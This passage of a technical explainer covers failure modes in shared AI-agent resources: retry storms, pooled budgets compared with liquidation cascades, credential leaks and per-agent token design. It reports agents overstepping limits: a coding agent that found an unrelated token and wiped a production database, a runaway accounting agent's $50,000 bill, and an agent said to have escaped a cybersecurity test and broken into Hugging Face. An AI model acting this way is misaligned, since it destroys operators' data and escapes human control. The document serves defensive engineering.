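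Agents add a layer of retries that no retry library counts. When a call still fails after the library's retries, the model may read the error message and make a new plan, such as trying another tool or starting the task again. The library treats each of these as a new request with a full set of attempts. If the model made two new plans after the first, the maximum number of attempts would rise from 27 to 81.

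Replanning may also have no built-in stopping point. *What Broke When We Let Agents Talk to Each Other*, one practitioner's unverified account, describes a system that sent failed steps back to a planning agent. The planner split each failed step into smaller ones, some of which also failed and were sent back. One address-conversion task grew to 847 steps over nearly four hours and cost more than $100. The steps failed because a reviewing agent rejected their output, but refused requests could start the same loop.

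A second attempt may also be less likely to succeed than the first. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models agents that keep a failed attempt in their context (the text they work from) and assumes that this raises the chance of error at every later step. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any error ruins it. With a 1% error rate per step, 82% of first attempts succeed. If the failed attempt raises the rate to 3%, only 54% of second attempts succeed. The longer context also means that each call uses more tokens when tokens are already scarce.

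### Agents that retry at the same moment

Agents that share a pool tend to be refused at the same time. If they all wait equally long, they retry together and some are refused again. Adding a random amount to each delay, which engineers call jitter, spreads out the retries. The usual advice is to combine jitter with exponential backoff, in which the delay grows after each failure, typically by doubling.

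Few developers seem to follow the advice on jitter. Mehan and Saluja searched 200 popular Python projects and found 113 retry settings in use, only one of which randomised its delay. About 31% retried with no delay. Their search missed many hand-written retry loops, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) found the effect in a test of AI conversations that lose their main provider and switch to a backup. In a stress test, 100 conversations switched at once to a provider that allowed 15 requests a minute, and all of them retried at the same fixed interval. The backup stayed unavailable until the whole system failed. Exponential backoff with jitter solved the problem, and the paper calls it "necessary and sufficient", but one set-up is too little evidence for that claim. Even with perfect timing, 100 requests would have needed nearly seven minutes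 under that limit, so the longer delays may have helped more than the randomness.

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, lists this as a general type and warns that agents can also run up charges for partly completed answers. Its evidence comes from the *ContinuityBench* test, so the two papers report the same experiment. It also records refused connections in the test's own relay program, so the provider's limit may not have been the only cause of failure.

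The practitioner's account also describes a case closer to the running example, in which eight agent instances shared an outside data service with a limit of 100 requests a minute. Each checked only its own use and judged that it had room for 15 to 20 requests. Together they sent about 140 in one minute, and the service refused about 40. All eight then backed off and retried at the same time, repeating this cycle for more than 20 minutes until automatic cut-offs stopped them.

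The refusals alone synchronized the agents' retries, so the agents didn't need to exchange messages. But the timing doesn't fully explain why the failure lasted so long, because forty resent requests would have fitted easily within the next minute's limit of 100. Something else probably kept the total above the limit, such as new requests from the same jobs or refused requests that counted towards the quota.

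### Which shared pools recover by themselves

In the retry-storm model, a retry takes the server as much work as the original request. But retries don't have to use up a rate limit. In the running example's token bucket, a refused request removes no tokens, so the bucket still supplies about 33,300 tokens a second however often the agents resend.

If the fault continues for 30 minutes after the bucket is empty and the healthy agents queue all the work they can't do, they will be about 2.8 million tokens behind. When the fault ends, the limit leaves 800,000 tokens a minute to spare, so the agents catch up in about three and a half minutes. Synchronized retries would slow this slightly but not prevent it. The system therefore recovers by itself once demand falls, provided the rate limit is the only constraint and refusals use no capacity.

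Recovery is less certain if refused requests count toward the limit, as they do according to OpenAI's guide. Suppose a provider counted every attempt in full over a rolling minute, and all 40 agents were blocked, each resending a 30,000-token request. One attempt by every agent would use 1,200,000 tokens, so the limit would cover only 1.67 attempts per agent each minute. If the agents retried at scattered times but more often than about every 36 seconds, the retries alone would keep the account over its limit. Jitter wouldn't help, because the agents would need longer delays. Joshi's harness gave up after about 260 seconds of constant overload. If it made all 18 attempts in that time, it averaged about one every 15 seconds, which would be too often for this fleet.

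A gateway that queues requests is closer to the server in the model. If agents give up after 60 seconds, requests start timing out when the queue exceeds one minute's allowance, or 2,000,000 tokens. Once the bucket is empty, the fault adds 170,000 tokens a minute to the queue, which reaches that limit in nearly 12 minutes. If agents then send everything twice and the gateway forwards both copies, normal demand doubles from 1,200,000 tokens a minute to 2,400,000. That exceeds the allowance, so stopping the faulty agent no longer ends the overload.

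That calculation assumes that new requests keep arriving whether or not earlier ones succeed, which isn't true of many agents. A coding agent waits for one answer before it makes its next call, so while it is blocked it only resends the same request. But customers keep writing in during an outage, so a company that starts a new agent for every message or ticket is much more exposed than one with a fixed number of agents working through a list.

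Repeated work can sustain an overload even when refused calls are free. Suppose a task takes 20 calls, and an agent restarts from the beginning whenever a call is refused. At a refusal rate of 7.8%, the agent makes about 52 calls on average to finish the task. The provider accepts and bills 48 of them, so the company pays 2.4 times the normal price for each task.

With a fixed number of agents, the work takes longer, and the rate limit recovers when the fault ends. If tasks keep arriving at the usual rate and each gets its own agent, accepted demand would have to rise to about 2.9 million tokens a minute to keep up. That exceeds the limit, so more calls fail and more tasks restart. Under these assumptions, a refusal rate of about 5% is enough to keep the failure going after the faulty agent has stopped.

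Removing all retries would therefore be a mistake. If each call had three independent attempts, the chance of losing it would fall from 7.8% to about 0.05%, and 99% of tasks would finish without a restart. Agents that save their progress would also lose less work when they fail. Retrying a single call is useful when refused calls use none of the shared capacity, but retries need one limit across all layers or a single component that sends them all, as in *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for agents' requests.

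## Shared budgets and what liquidation cascades teach about them

A spent budget doesn't refill until the next month, so a fault that lasts a week and a half can stop a fleet for the rest of the current month.

The 40 agents normally cost $38,016 a month, which leaves $21,984 of the $60,000 budget unspent. The faulty agent uses 1,000,000 tokens a minute, which cost $3, and it keeps running at night and at weekends. At $4,320 a day, it uses up the spare money in about five days. Each further day of the fault costs as much as running the other 39 agents for two and a half working days, so the budget will run out before the end of the month.

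All 40 agents stop when total spending reaches $60,000. If the fault began on Monday the 1st and nobody noticed, that would happen on Thursday the 11th, with 13 working days still to go. A fault that began on Wednesday the 24th would stop the fleet on Monday the 29th. (These sums treat requests above the rate limit as if the provider had served them, which doesn't change either date.)

This can happen without triggering the rate limit. An agent that reads 830,000 tokens a minute would have no requests refused, but would use up the spare money in just over six days. Even 177,000 tokens a minute, less than 9% of the limit, would exhaust the budget by the end of a 30-day month if the agent never paused.

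### An accounting agent that spent $50,000 in an hour

A real case, which involved no attacker, was much faster. Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, reported it in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) covered it in the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) relays the details in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial-services company had an agent that reconciled anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent then tried repeatedly to correct the record. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

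That is about $3.33 a call and at least 250 calls a minute. At that rate of spending, the running example's spare $21,984 would last 26 minutes. But the example's agents couldn't spend that fast on the model, because their rate limit of 2,000,000 tokens a minute caps spending at $6 a minute. Even at that limit, the fleet would need nearly seven days to spend $60,000. The model's rate limit doesn't slow spending on other paid services, so an agent that can call them could spend faster unless they have limits of their own. Churchill doesn't say whether other agents depended on the same account, so the case is evidence of how fast one agent can spend, not of a budget failure that spread.

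Alerts based on billing data would have come too late. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's activity log records an agent's call within minutes, but the call's cost appears in the billing data a day later. During that day, the faulty background agent would spend another $4,320, and the accounting agent would have run up its whole bill. Automatic budget actions also lag, because Amazon evaluates them only when it refreshes the budget figures. One practitioner quoted by InfoQ estimated that a thief with a stolen key could run up $14,000 before such an action took effect. Churchill recommends having software check a spending ceiling before each paid call and block any call that would exceed it.

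The accounting agent needed its own limit. When a fleet shares one budget, a single agent's losses can also stop agents that did nothing wrong. Financial exchanges have dealt with a similar problem for years and have published rules for it.

### How a liquidation works

A trader who borrows to make a larger bet has to put up collateral, money that the exchange can take if the bet loses. Chitra (2026), in *Autodeleveraging*, gives an example from the market for perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 and takes a $10,000 position that gains value if the price rises. The position is ten times the collateral, so the trader has tenfold leverage. If the price falls by 10%, the trader loses the full $1,000. In general, with leverage of *ℓ*, a fall of 1/*ℓ* wipes out the collateral.

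Any further loss would fall on the exchange, so the exchange closes the position before then, perhaps when the price has fallen by 9% and $100 of collateral is left. This forced closure is called a liquidation. If the exchange can sell at a price between 9% and 10% below the starting point, nobody else loses anything.

Sometimes the exchange can't sell in time. If the price drops by 12% before it sells, the position has lost $1,200 and the account is $200 short. Exchanges keep an insurance fund for such shortfalls, but many accounts may fall short at once.

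### When one forced sale causes the next

A forced sale pushes the price down. If the price then reaches the level at which the exchange must close another account, that account's sale pushes it down further. This liquidation cascade continues as long as each forced sale moves the price at least as far as the next account's threshold.

Suppose an exchange must close ten accounts at different thresholds, the first when the price has fallen by 1%, the second at 2%, and so on up to 10%. Bad news lowers the price by 1%, which triggers the first forced sale. If each forced sale lowers the price by another 1.2 percentage points, the first takes the total fall to 2.2%, past the second threshold, and the second takes it to 3.4%, past the third. The exchange eventually closes all ten accounts, and the 1% fall becomes a 13% fall. If each sale lowers the price by only 0.8 points, the first takes the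 total fall to 1.8%, so the second account stays open and the cascade stops.

| Fall caused by each forced sale | Fall caused by the news | Accounts closed | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points | 1% | 10 | 13% |
| 0.8 points | 1% | 1 | 1.8% |
| 0.8 points | 2% | 6 | 6.8% |
| 0.8 points | 3% | 10 | 11% |

The last two rows show that a cascade can do a lot of damage even in a market below the critical point. A larger shock closes several accounts at once, and their combined sales reach thresholds that a single sale would not. With 0.8 points the process would still stop eventually, however many accounts there were, whereas with 1.2 points it would stop only when it ran out of accounts.

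Researchers describe this with a branching ratio, *λ*, the average amount of further forced selling that each dollar of forced selling causes. In the example it is the effect of one sale divided by the gap between thresholds, or 1.2 in the first row and 0.8 in the others. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, writes it for a real market as

*λ* = *k* × *ρ*

where *k* is the relative fall in price per dollar of forced selling, and *ρ* is the value of the positions that the exchange would have to close per unit of relative fall. If *λ* is below 1, an initial amount *V* of forced selling grows to a total of about *V*/(1 − *λ*). At 0.8 that is a fivefold increase. At 1 or above, the formula has no finite answer.

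Garcia Seuma then measured the ratio during the largest liquidation event in crypto futures, on 10 October 2025, using data from Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every position and every forced trade. The ratio was about 0.1 to 0.2 throughout, so each dollar of forced selling led to only 11 to 25 cents more. The chain reaction therefore accounted for a small part of the damage, partly because Hyperliquid's own backstop absorbed 63% of the forced selling privately, which kept it from pushing down the public price. The size of the initial shock, the number of positions in its path and the disappearance of buyers mattered more. The measurement covers one event on one exchange, and it can't rule out that selling spread between exchanges.

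The chain model also forecast crashes poorly. Of seven crashes from 2022 to 2025, only four were preceded by a higher *λ* than in the typical comparable decline, about as many as chance would produce. Higher values of *λ* were not associated with more severe crashes either.

The October crash was therefore more like a fleet's pool failures than the domino picture suggests. Most of the traders lost their positions because the same fall in price hit all of them. Similarly, the 40 agents all stop when the budget runs out because they share it, without one agent causing the next to stop.

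### Pooled collateral and pooled budgets

Traders can choose how much of their money each position puts at risk. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) defines isolated margin as posting separate collateral for positions in different assets. Under cross margin, one pool of collateral backs all of a trader's positions.

Suppose a trader has two positions of $10,000 in different assets, with $1,000 of collateral for each. If the first asset falls by 15% under isolated margin, the exchange closes that position and the trader loses $1,000, but the second position stays open. Under cross margin, the full $2,000 backs both positions, so the trader can absorb the $1,500 loss from the same fall and keep both open. But if the first asset falls by 20%, the loss uses up the full $2,000, and the exchange closes the second position too, even though the second asset's price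 hasn't moved.

A shared budget works like cross margin, with the company as the trader and its agents as the positions. The company could instead give each of the 40 agents its own $1,500. The faulty agent, at $3 a minute, would spend that in 500 minutes and stop, without affecting the other 39. The drawback is that agents could no longer use each other's unspent money. An agent that needed $2,000 in an unusually busy month would also stop, while the others left more than $21,000 unspent between them.

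A shared budget therefore works better than separate ones when agents' needs vary a little, but worse when a single agent can lose control. Traders face the same choice between pooled and separate collateral, but pooling has an added advantage for them because their positions can offset each other. A trader who bets on one asset and against a similar one loses on one position roughly what the other gains, and pooled collateral takes account of that. Agents don't earn money back into the budget, so one agent can offer another only what it hasn't spent.

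Pooling also makes the spare money look larger than it is. Each team that checks the budget at the start of the month can see that $21,984 is likely to be left over, and can reasonably plan to use some of it. If the owners of all 40 agents each planned to use the full amount, their plans would total $879,360. *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation* (Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer, 2012) criticizes a similar habit in finance. Funds value their holdings at the current market price, which they could get only if they sold very little. The paper proposes valuing a position at what the fund would receive if it had to sell it. For a shared budget, the equivalent is to count the spare money once and estimate how much of it would be left after a bad week.

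### Closing profitable positions to cover a shortfall

When liquidations fail and the insurance fund is empty, an exchange owes its winning traders more than it has. Many crypto exchanges then use auto-deleveraging, forcibly closing profitable positions on the other side of the market. Every bet that the price will rise has a matching bet that it will fall. If no one will take over a failed bet on a rise, the exchange can cancel it against another trader's successful bet on a fall, at a price that leaves the exchange solvent. The trader with the successful bet may have been careful throughout and had no dealings with the one who failed.

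An exchange needs a rule for whose position to close first. According to Chitra, exchanges with well over 95% of the trading volume use a formula that the exchange BitMEX introduced. It multiplies a trader's percentage profit by their leverage. A trader with a 40% profit and tenfold leverage scores 4, while one with a 150% profit and twofold leverage scores 3, so the exchange closes the first trader's position completely before it turns to the second's.

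Campbell and colleagues argue for a different rule, under which the exchange reduces the position of the most leveraged trader until their leverage matches the next trader's, then reduces both together. Suppose three traders have $1,000 each in their accounts and leverage of 10, 6 and 2, and the exchange has to close $6,000 of positions. It closes $4,000 of the first trader's position, leaving the first two with $6,000 each, then closes another $1,000 of each. This leaves the three with leverage of 5, 5 and 2. A queue that started with the first trader would close all $6,000 from that trader's position and leave the second at 6. Campbell and colleagues prove that, for a market in one asset with isolated margin, their rule minimises the exchange's risk of further losses. Traders also gain nothing under this rule by splitting one account into several, whereas they can under the BitMEX formula.

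Hyperliquid's version was tested hardest on 10 October 2025, when the US government announced tariffs on Chinese imports. Within 24 hours, exchanges had liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged positions, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). On Hyperliquid, auto-deleveraging closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. In *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026) place these closures between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC and count about 16 rounds of a mechanism that its designers had expected to run once.

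Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from profitable traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. That corresponds to about $654 million of positions, nearly a third of the total. When Chitra and colleagues replayed the event with other rules, the excess under the best rule was about $3 million.

These estimates compare what Hyperliquid took with the least it could have taken. They don't show that the traders ended up poorer than if the exchange had left them alone. Campbell and colleagues cite an analysis by Jia and others which found that the closed positions had turned out well, because they were bets on a fall and the exchange closed them near the bottom, before prices recovered. Results varied between traders because there were several waves of closures and a trader's place in the queue made a difference. The rule seems to have closed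 more than it had to, but it is much less clear who lost by it and how much.

### Funds that turned out to hold the same positions

The traders in October 2025 at least knew they were using the same exchange, whereas in August 2007 a group of hedge funds lost heavily in a few days through a link most of them didn't know about. These were quantitative funds, which choose shares by computer model. Many were also market-neutral, which means they bought some shares and bet against others so that the effects of a general rise or fall would cancel out.

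The best-known account is by Khandani and Lo, who tested a simple strategy of this type on historical prices. According to *WARNING* (2010), a later paper by Lo and Mueller, the simulated strategy lost about 25% in three days with $8 of positions for every dollar of capital. Assuming normally distributed returns with the strategy's 2006 volatility, the chance of such a loss was about one in 800 billion, so either the funds were extremely unlucky or the model left something out.

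On Khandani and Lo's explanation, it left out the other funds. One or more large funds probably closed positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. This pushed down the prices of shares they had bought and pushed up the prices of those they had bet against. Funds with similar models held similar positions, so they lost money too, and some of them also cut their positions. The funds learned from these losses that they had been making the same trades, which their own records couldn't show. A sharp but incomplete recovery followed within days, which fits forced selling better than bad news about the companies. Khandani and Lo had to infer all this from prices, because the funds' positions were private.

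Selling assets to reduce leverage can raise it at first, as Caccioli and colleagues explain. For example, a fund with $100 million of shares and $90 million of debt has $10 million of its own capital, so its leverage is 10. If it sells a tenth of the shares at an average of 1% below the old price, and the sale leaves the market price 1.5% lower, the fund repays $9.9 million of debt and still has shares worth $88.65 million. Its capital falls to $8.55 million and its leverage rises to about 10.4. This initial rise always happens because the first sales move the price most. Above a critical level of leverage, the fund can't get out of debt by selling its shares. Ordinary risk measures don't reveal the problem in advance.

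Something like August 2007 happened again in 2020. According to *Quant Bust 2020* (2020), heavy selling of index funds and futures disrupted the usual relationships between similar shares, which the quantitative funds relied on. Managers who had passed their loss limits then also sold, often haphazardly, and disrupted those relationships further.

The funds of 2007 are probably the closest financial match for agents with a hidden link. They didn't message each other and would have looked independent on any diagram. Each could pass its own risk tests because those tests assumed nobody else would be selling. Similarly, the faulty agent passes when a team tests it alone.

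### Deciding which agents stop first

A spend cap imposes its own crude form of deleveraging. The provider can't know which of the 40 agents matter most, so it refuses them all at once when the cap is reached. If the company wants them to stop in a particular order, it has to choose that order and enforce it before then.

It could decide, for instance, to stop the background and coding agents once the remaining budget falls to what the customer-facing agents need for the rest of the month. The 15 customer-facing agents cost $648 a working day. If the fault began on the 1st, this rule would take effect late on Tuesday the 9th, with roughly $9,700 left for 15 more working days. The faulty agent would stop along with the other 24 background and coding agents, and customers would get answers until the end of the month. Without the rule, all 40 agents would stop two days later.

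A company choosing which agents to stop has an easier job than an exchange choosing which positions to close. An exchange has to treat its customers even-handedly, and it closes profitable positions because only those can offset the failed ones. A company can favor some of its agents over others. It can also look for the agent at fault, and if it finds that agent in time, no other agent has to stop.

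Some lessons from exchanges still apply. Under the BitMEX rule, the exchange closes each position entirely before starting on the next, and Campbell and colleagues found that Hyperliquid's closures in practice depended little on who had the most leverage. Cutting the heaviest users' usage first, and only as far as necessary, would disturb fewer agents. Fair-sharing rules for rate limits work in much the same way. Account splitting is a problem for fleets too. If the company gave every agent an equal share, a team that divided one agent into ten would get ten shares, whether it meant to or not.

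The order also needs to be settled in advance. In March 2022 the price of nickel rose so quickly on the London Metal Exchange that losses threatened to exhaust the exchange's reserves. The exchange suspended trading and cancelled completed trades instead of applying a published rule for sharing the losses. Campbell and colleagues point to the lawsuits that followed and the lasting damage to confidence. A manager who has to choose between the sales team's agents and the engineers' agents with an hour's budget left is in a similar position on a smaller scale.

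Any rule that shares losses also weakens the incentive to avoid them. Chitra describes this as moral hazard. Traders can take more risk if the winners will cover their losses, and in his model the problem grows with the size of the exchange. A team that spends from a common budget has a similar incentive, because the other teams bear most of the cost of its waste. The problem eases if the company stops the heaviest spenders first, because wasteful spending then makes a team more likely to be stopped.

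### Where the comparison fails

When an exchange closes a trader's position, the sale lowers the asset's price and hurts everyone else who holds it. Most of a fleet's shared pools have no such price effect. A million tokens cost $3 whether one agent wants them or 40 do, and stopping an agent leaves more tokens and money for the others. In the terms of the ten-account example, the branching ratio is zero or even negative, and stopping agents makes the next failure less likely. A company should therefore be much quicker to stop an agent than an exchange is to close a position.

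There are exceptions. If interrupted agents restart their tasks from the beginning, each stop adds to the demand on the pool, and the ratio can rise above zero. An email account's reputation can also get worse when healthy agents leave. If the company in the earlier email example responded to its 10.3% bounce rate by pausing the customer-facing agents but not the background agent using the old mailing list, 80% of new messages would bounce. Computing capacity bought at auction has a real price that rises with demand, so the comparison with a market is quite close there.

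Quotas also refill, though a budget may take until the 1st of the month. But if an exchange closes a trader's position at the bottom of a crash, the trader doesn't get it back when the price recovers. The company can end a budget failure immediately by raising the cap, at a known cost of $4,320 for each day the fault had run. Traders can similarly add collateral, but on 10 October they would have had minutes to do it.

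The biggest difference may be that one operator owns the whole fleet of agents. In 2007 no fund could see what the others held, and even researchers had trouble finding out afterwards. *Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk* (2016) searched institutions' reported holdings for funds that had changed their portfolios in unusually similar ways. The reports came almost two months after the losses and left out bets that prices would fall, so the forced sales probably didn't show up. A company can look up what each of its agents spent yesterday if they use separate keys, and it can switch one off without anyone's permission.

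But seeing the whole pool isn't enough to protect it. Every position on Hyperliquid was public on 10 October 2025, and the exchange still had to close $2.1 billion worth. The accounting agent's employer could presumably have looked up its spending too. Both events were over within an hour, and many companies take longer than that to read a billing alert.

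## Leaks, revocation and suspension of shared credentials and accounts

A company can fix a budget failure by raising its own spending cap. It has fewer options when a shared credential leaks, because revoking the credential stops every agent that uses it. If a provider suspends the whole account, the company may only be able to appeal and wait.

### What agents have in common when they share a credential

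Agents that use the same credential have the same authority, appear under the same name in logs and lose access at the same moment.

A faulty or hijacked agent can therefore do anything the credential allows. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a mismatched credential. According to the AI Incident Database, it then found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete data at the company's hosting provider, Railway. Railway recovered the data, but the disruption lasted 30 hours.

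Accounts differ on why the access token was so powerful. According to the incident database, Railway was at fault for offering no narrower type. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower types existed, but the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job needed. Either way, the agent's own actions started the incident, with no attacker involved.

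A shared name in the logs makes such an accident harder to contain. If the 20 coding agents act as one GitHub user and that user deletes a project, the company can't tell from the log which agent did it. Unless other records narrow it down, the company has to stop all 20. If the agents also share one access token, the company can't revoke the responsible agent's access without revoking the others' too.

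### Revoking a leaked key before or after replacing it

Suppose an engineer finds the fleet's model key in a public code repository at 10:00 on a working day. All 40 agents use the key, and replacing it takes four minutes per agent, one agent at a time.

If the company revokes the key immediately, all 40 agents stop. If it restores the customer-facing agents first, the last of them returns after an hour, and they are down for 32 minutes on average. If each of them normally handles six customers an hour, about 48 customers get no answer. The last of the other agents returns after 160 minutes.

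The company could instead install the new key everywhere before revoking the old one. No agent would have to stop, but a thief could use the old key for 160 minutes. A thief who used the 800,000 tokens a minute that the fleet leaves unused would cost the company $384 over that time. A thief who used more would cause some requests to be refused, but the combined bill for the fleet and the thief couldn't exceed $6 a minute.

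Based on those figures, the company should replace the key first. But an Anthropic key also gives access to the files in its workspace, so the thief might read customers' documents, and revoking the key later wouldn't undo that. If a leaked credential lets someone read private data, issue refunds or delete records, the company should normally revoke it at once and accept the outage.

The company can reduce both losses by installing a new key quickly. If it could update all 40 agents together in five minutes, installing the new key before revoking the old one would expose $12 of tokens, while revoking the old one first would leave seven or eight customers without an answer. If each agent had its own key, only one agent would stop, for four minutes.

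Revocation may be slow to take effect. Rankiteo's *OpenAI Codex Authentication Tokens Stolen in codexui-android npm Supply Chain Attack* mentions, without giving details, research showing that deleted Google keys can keep working for up to 23 minutes. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, relays the security firm Safeguard's advice to call the provider with the old key after revoking it and confirm that the call fails.

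### Leaks at a shared supplier

Suppliers that hold their customers' credentials can connect companies that have never dealt with each other. Customers of Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, linked it to services such as Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. The link used OAuth, a standard that lets one program act in another without the user's password. The program holds an access token for immediate use and often a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens.

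Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole Drift's access tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. CPO Magazine reports in *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* that up to 700 customers were affected.

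On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift, which also disconnected customers whose data the attackers had not touched. Salesforce later disabled its links with all of Salesloft's products, according to the security company Field Effect. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also read email in a very small number of its customers' accounts, and it disabled the link between Drift and Google Workspace, including for customers the attackers had not reached.

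Salesloft revoked the credentials one day after it confirmed the breach and 12 days after the first known data theft. Faster revocation would have helped little unless someone had also noticed the theft sooner. Meanwhile, the attackers had searched the stolen records for passwords and AWS keys, so customers had to find and replace those too.

Drift's shared identity complicated the investigation because the attackers' activity could appear in a customer's Salesforce logs under the same user as the chat agent's ordinary work. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to look for unusual activity by that user and for the network addresses and software names that the attackers had used. Nothing in their account suggests that the chat agent misbehaved.

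A similar leak in October 2026 exposed model keys. OpenCode makes a widely used coding agent and runs Console, an optional service where teams can store their OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys. Console calls the provider on the team's behalf, so team members can use the models without seeing the key. This protects the key from careless staff but puts many customers' keys in one place.

An intruder reached an old OpenCode system on the night of 16 October, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). The next morning OpenCode told the affected customers, 1.4% of Console's users, to revoke their keys with each provider. The provider would still accept a copy of a key that had been deleted only from Console. A Console budget couldn't limit a thief's spending, because Console counts only the requests that pass through it.

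One user reported losing $281 through an OpenAI key and $168 through an Anthropic key, and another put his losses at $1,700. A third reported about €200 of unauthorised Google usage, which apparently led Google to suspend the project. These are the users' own reports, and OpenCode has said only that the keys may have been exposed. It linked the breach to a "large-scale distillation attack", meaning an effort to collect a model's answers to train a rival model, but didn't explain the connection.

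Some customers may not have had time to choose between revoking and replacing. 新智元's *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's Lydia Hallie as saying the company had forcibly deactivated every Claude key it suspected had leaked. That would have stopped any agent still using one of those keys, whether or not its owner had a replacement ready. The report also says heavy use triggered automatic top-ups on some accounts, so a prepaid balance limits a thief's spending only if automatic top-ups are off.

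The OpenCode and Drift breaches both began with intrusions, and no agent's conduct is known to have caused either. But in July 2026 an agent did force Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to replace credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous agent that broke into the company's systems, collected cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) attributes the attack to an OpenAI model that had escaped from a cybersecurity test, with no human directing it. A company may therefore have to revoke its own agents' credentials because of someone else's agent.

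### Giving each agent its own identity

A company can reduce the damage from a leak in four steps:

1. Give each agent its own identity and record a named owner for it.
2. Replace stored keys, where the service allows it, with access tokens that expire within minutes and work only for the task in hand.
3. Make each access token name both the agent and the person whose authority it is using.
4. Practise revoking an agent's identity before an emergency.

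OAuth token exchange, defined in the internet standard RFC 8693, can handle the second and third steps. (A "token" here is a credential, not a unit of text.) A program sends the credentials it already has to a token service, which checks them and returns one that grants narrower access.

Suppose a customer-facing agent called `support-07` needs to refund an order. Dana owns the customer-facing agents and has approved them to issue refunds. The agent sends the company's token service a request with these fields:

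| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | `urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange` | Identifies the request as a token exchange |
| `subject_token` | A credential recording Dana's approval, valid only at the token service | Shows whose authority the agent wants to use |
| `actor_token` | A signed proof that the caller is `support-07` | Shows which agent will act |
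| `audience` | `payments` | Names the service that will receive the new access token |
| `scope` | `refund:create` | Names the permission requested |

Two more fields give the format of each credential. The proof in `actor_token` can come from workload identity, in which the platform running the agent issues a short-lived signed statement of the agent's identity, so the agent has no permanent password or key that could leak.

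The token service checks both credentials and looks up whether `support-07` may issue refunds for Dana. If both checks pass, it returns an access token with `expires_in` set to, say, 300 seconds. In the token, `sub` identifies Dana and `act` identifies `support-07`, so the payment service can log both names with the refund. If the background agent that sorts payment records made the same request, the token service would refuse it because the company hasn't approved that agent for refunds. The payment service still has to check the amount, since `refund:create` doesn't limit it.

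If an agent passes part of a job to a helper agent, a second exchange can put the helper's name in `act` and keep `support-07` nested inside it. The log then shows the whole chain, but under the standard only the current agent's name counts in deciding what to allow.

A thief could use the access token for at most five minutes, and only for refunds. The credentials stolen from Salesloft still worked in August, at least five weeks after the intrusion McDermott describes.

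Short token lifetimes don't stop every theft. *OpenAI Codex Authentication Tokens Stolen in npm Supply Chain Attack*, by the security vendor Kiteworks, describes malicious software that took refresh tokens from a file used by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A thief can use a refresh token to keep getting new access tokens, so an agent shouldn't store one if it can use workload identity instead. Even a short-lived access token may last long enough for a thief, who may need only seconds. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026), a flaw in Codex could have exposed its GitHub access tokens even though they were short-lived. An attacker who controls the agent can also request a new access token whenever the old one expires.

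To stop such an attacker, the company disables the agent's identity at the token service. The agent can't get new access tokens, but those it already holds may work until they expire, because RFC 8693 doesn't require the token service to cancel them. If each token lasts five minutes, the agent loses access within five minutes.

The shorter lifetime has a price, because the token service is itself a pool. Suppose agents reuse each access token until it expires, and their expiry times are spread evenly. If the token service stops for *D* minutes and access tokens last *T* minutes, the share of agents that lose access before it returns is

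min(1, *D*/*T*)

If the service that issues access tokens went down for ten minutes, all 40 agents would stop if their tokens lasted five minutes, but only about seven would stop if the tokens lasted an hour. However, a thief could use a stolen one-hour token for up to an hour. A company could use five-minute tokens for refunds and deletions, and one-hour tokens for reading public documentation.

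If a service accepts only permanent keys, the company's gateway can hold the key and accept short-lived access tokens from the agents. The company can then stop one agent at the gateway without affecting the other 39, and when the key changes, it only has to update the gateway. But the gateway then holds a key worth stealing, as Console did, so the company still needs a fast way to replace the key.

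The company can test revocation by disabling one background agent during working hours, recording how long it keeps working, and checking that no other agent stops. If another one does, the two share a credential that the inventory missed. The company should also replace the gateway's key at a quiet time, following the same steps it would use in an emergency, and measure how long that takes.

### When the provider suspends the whole organisation

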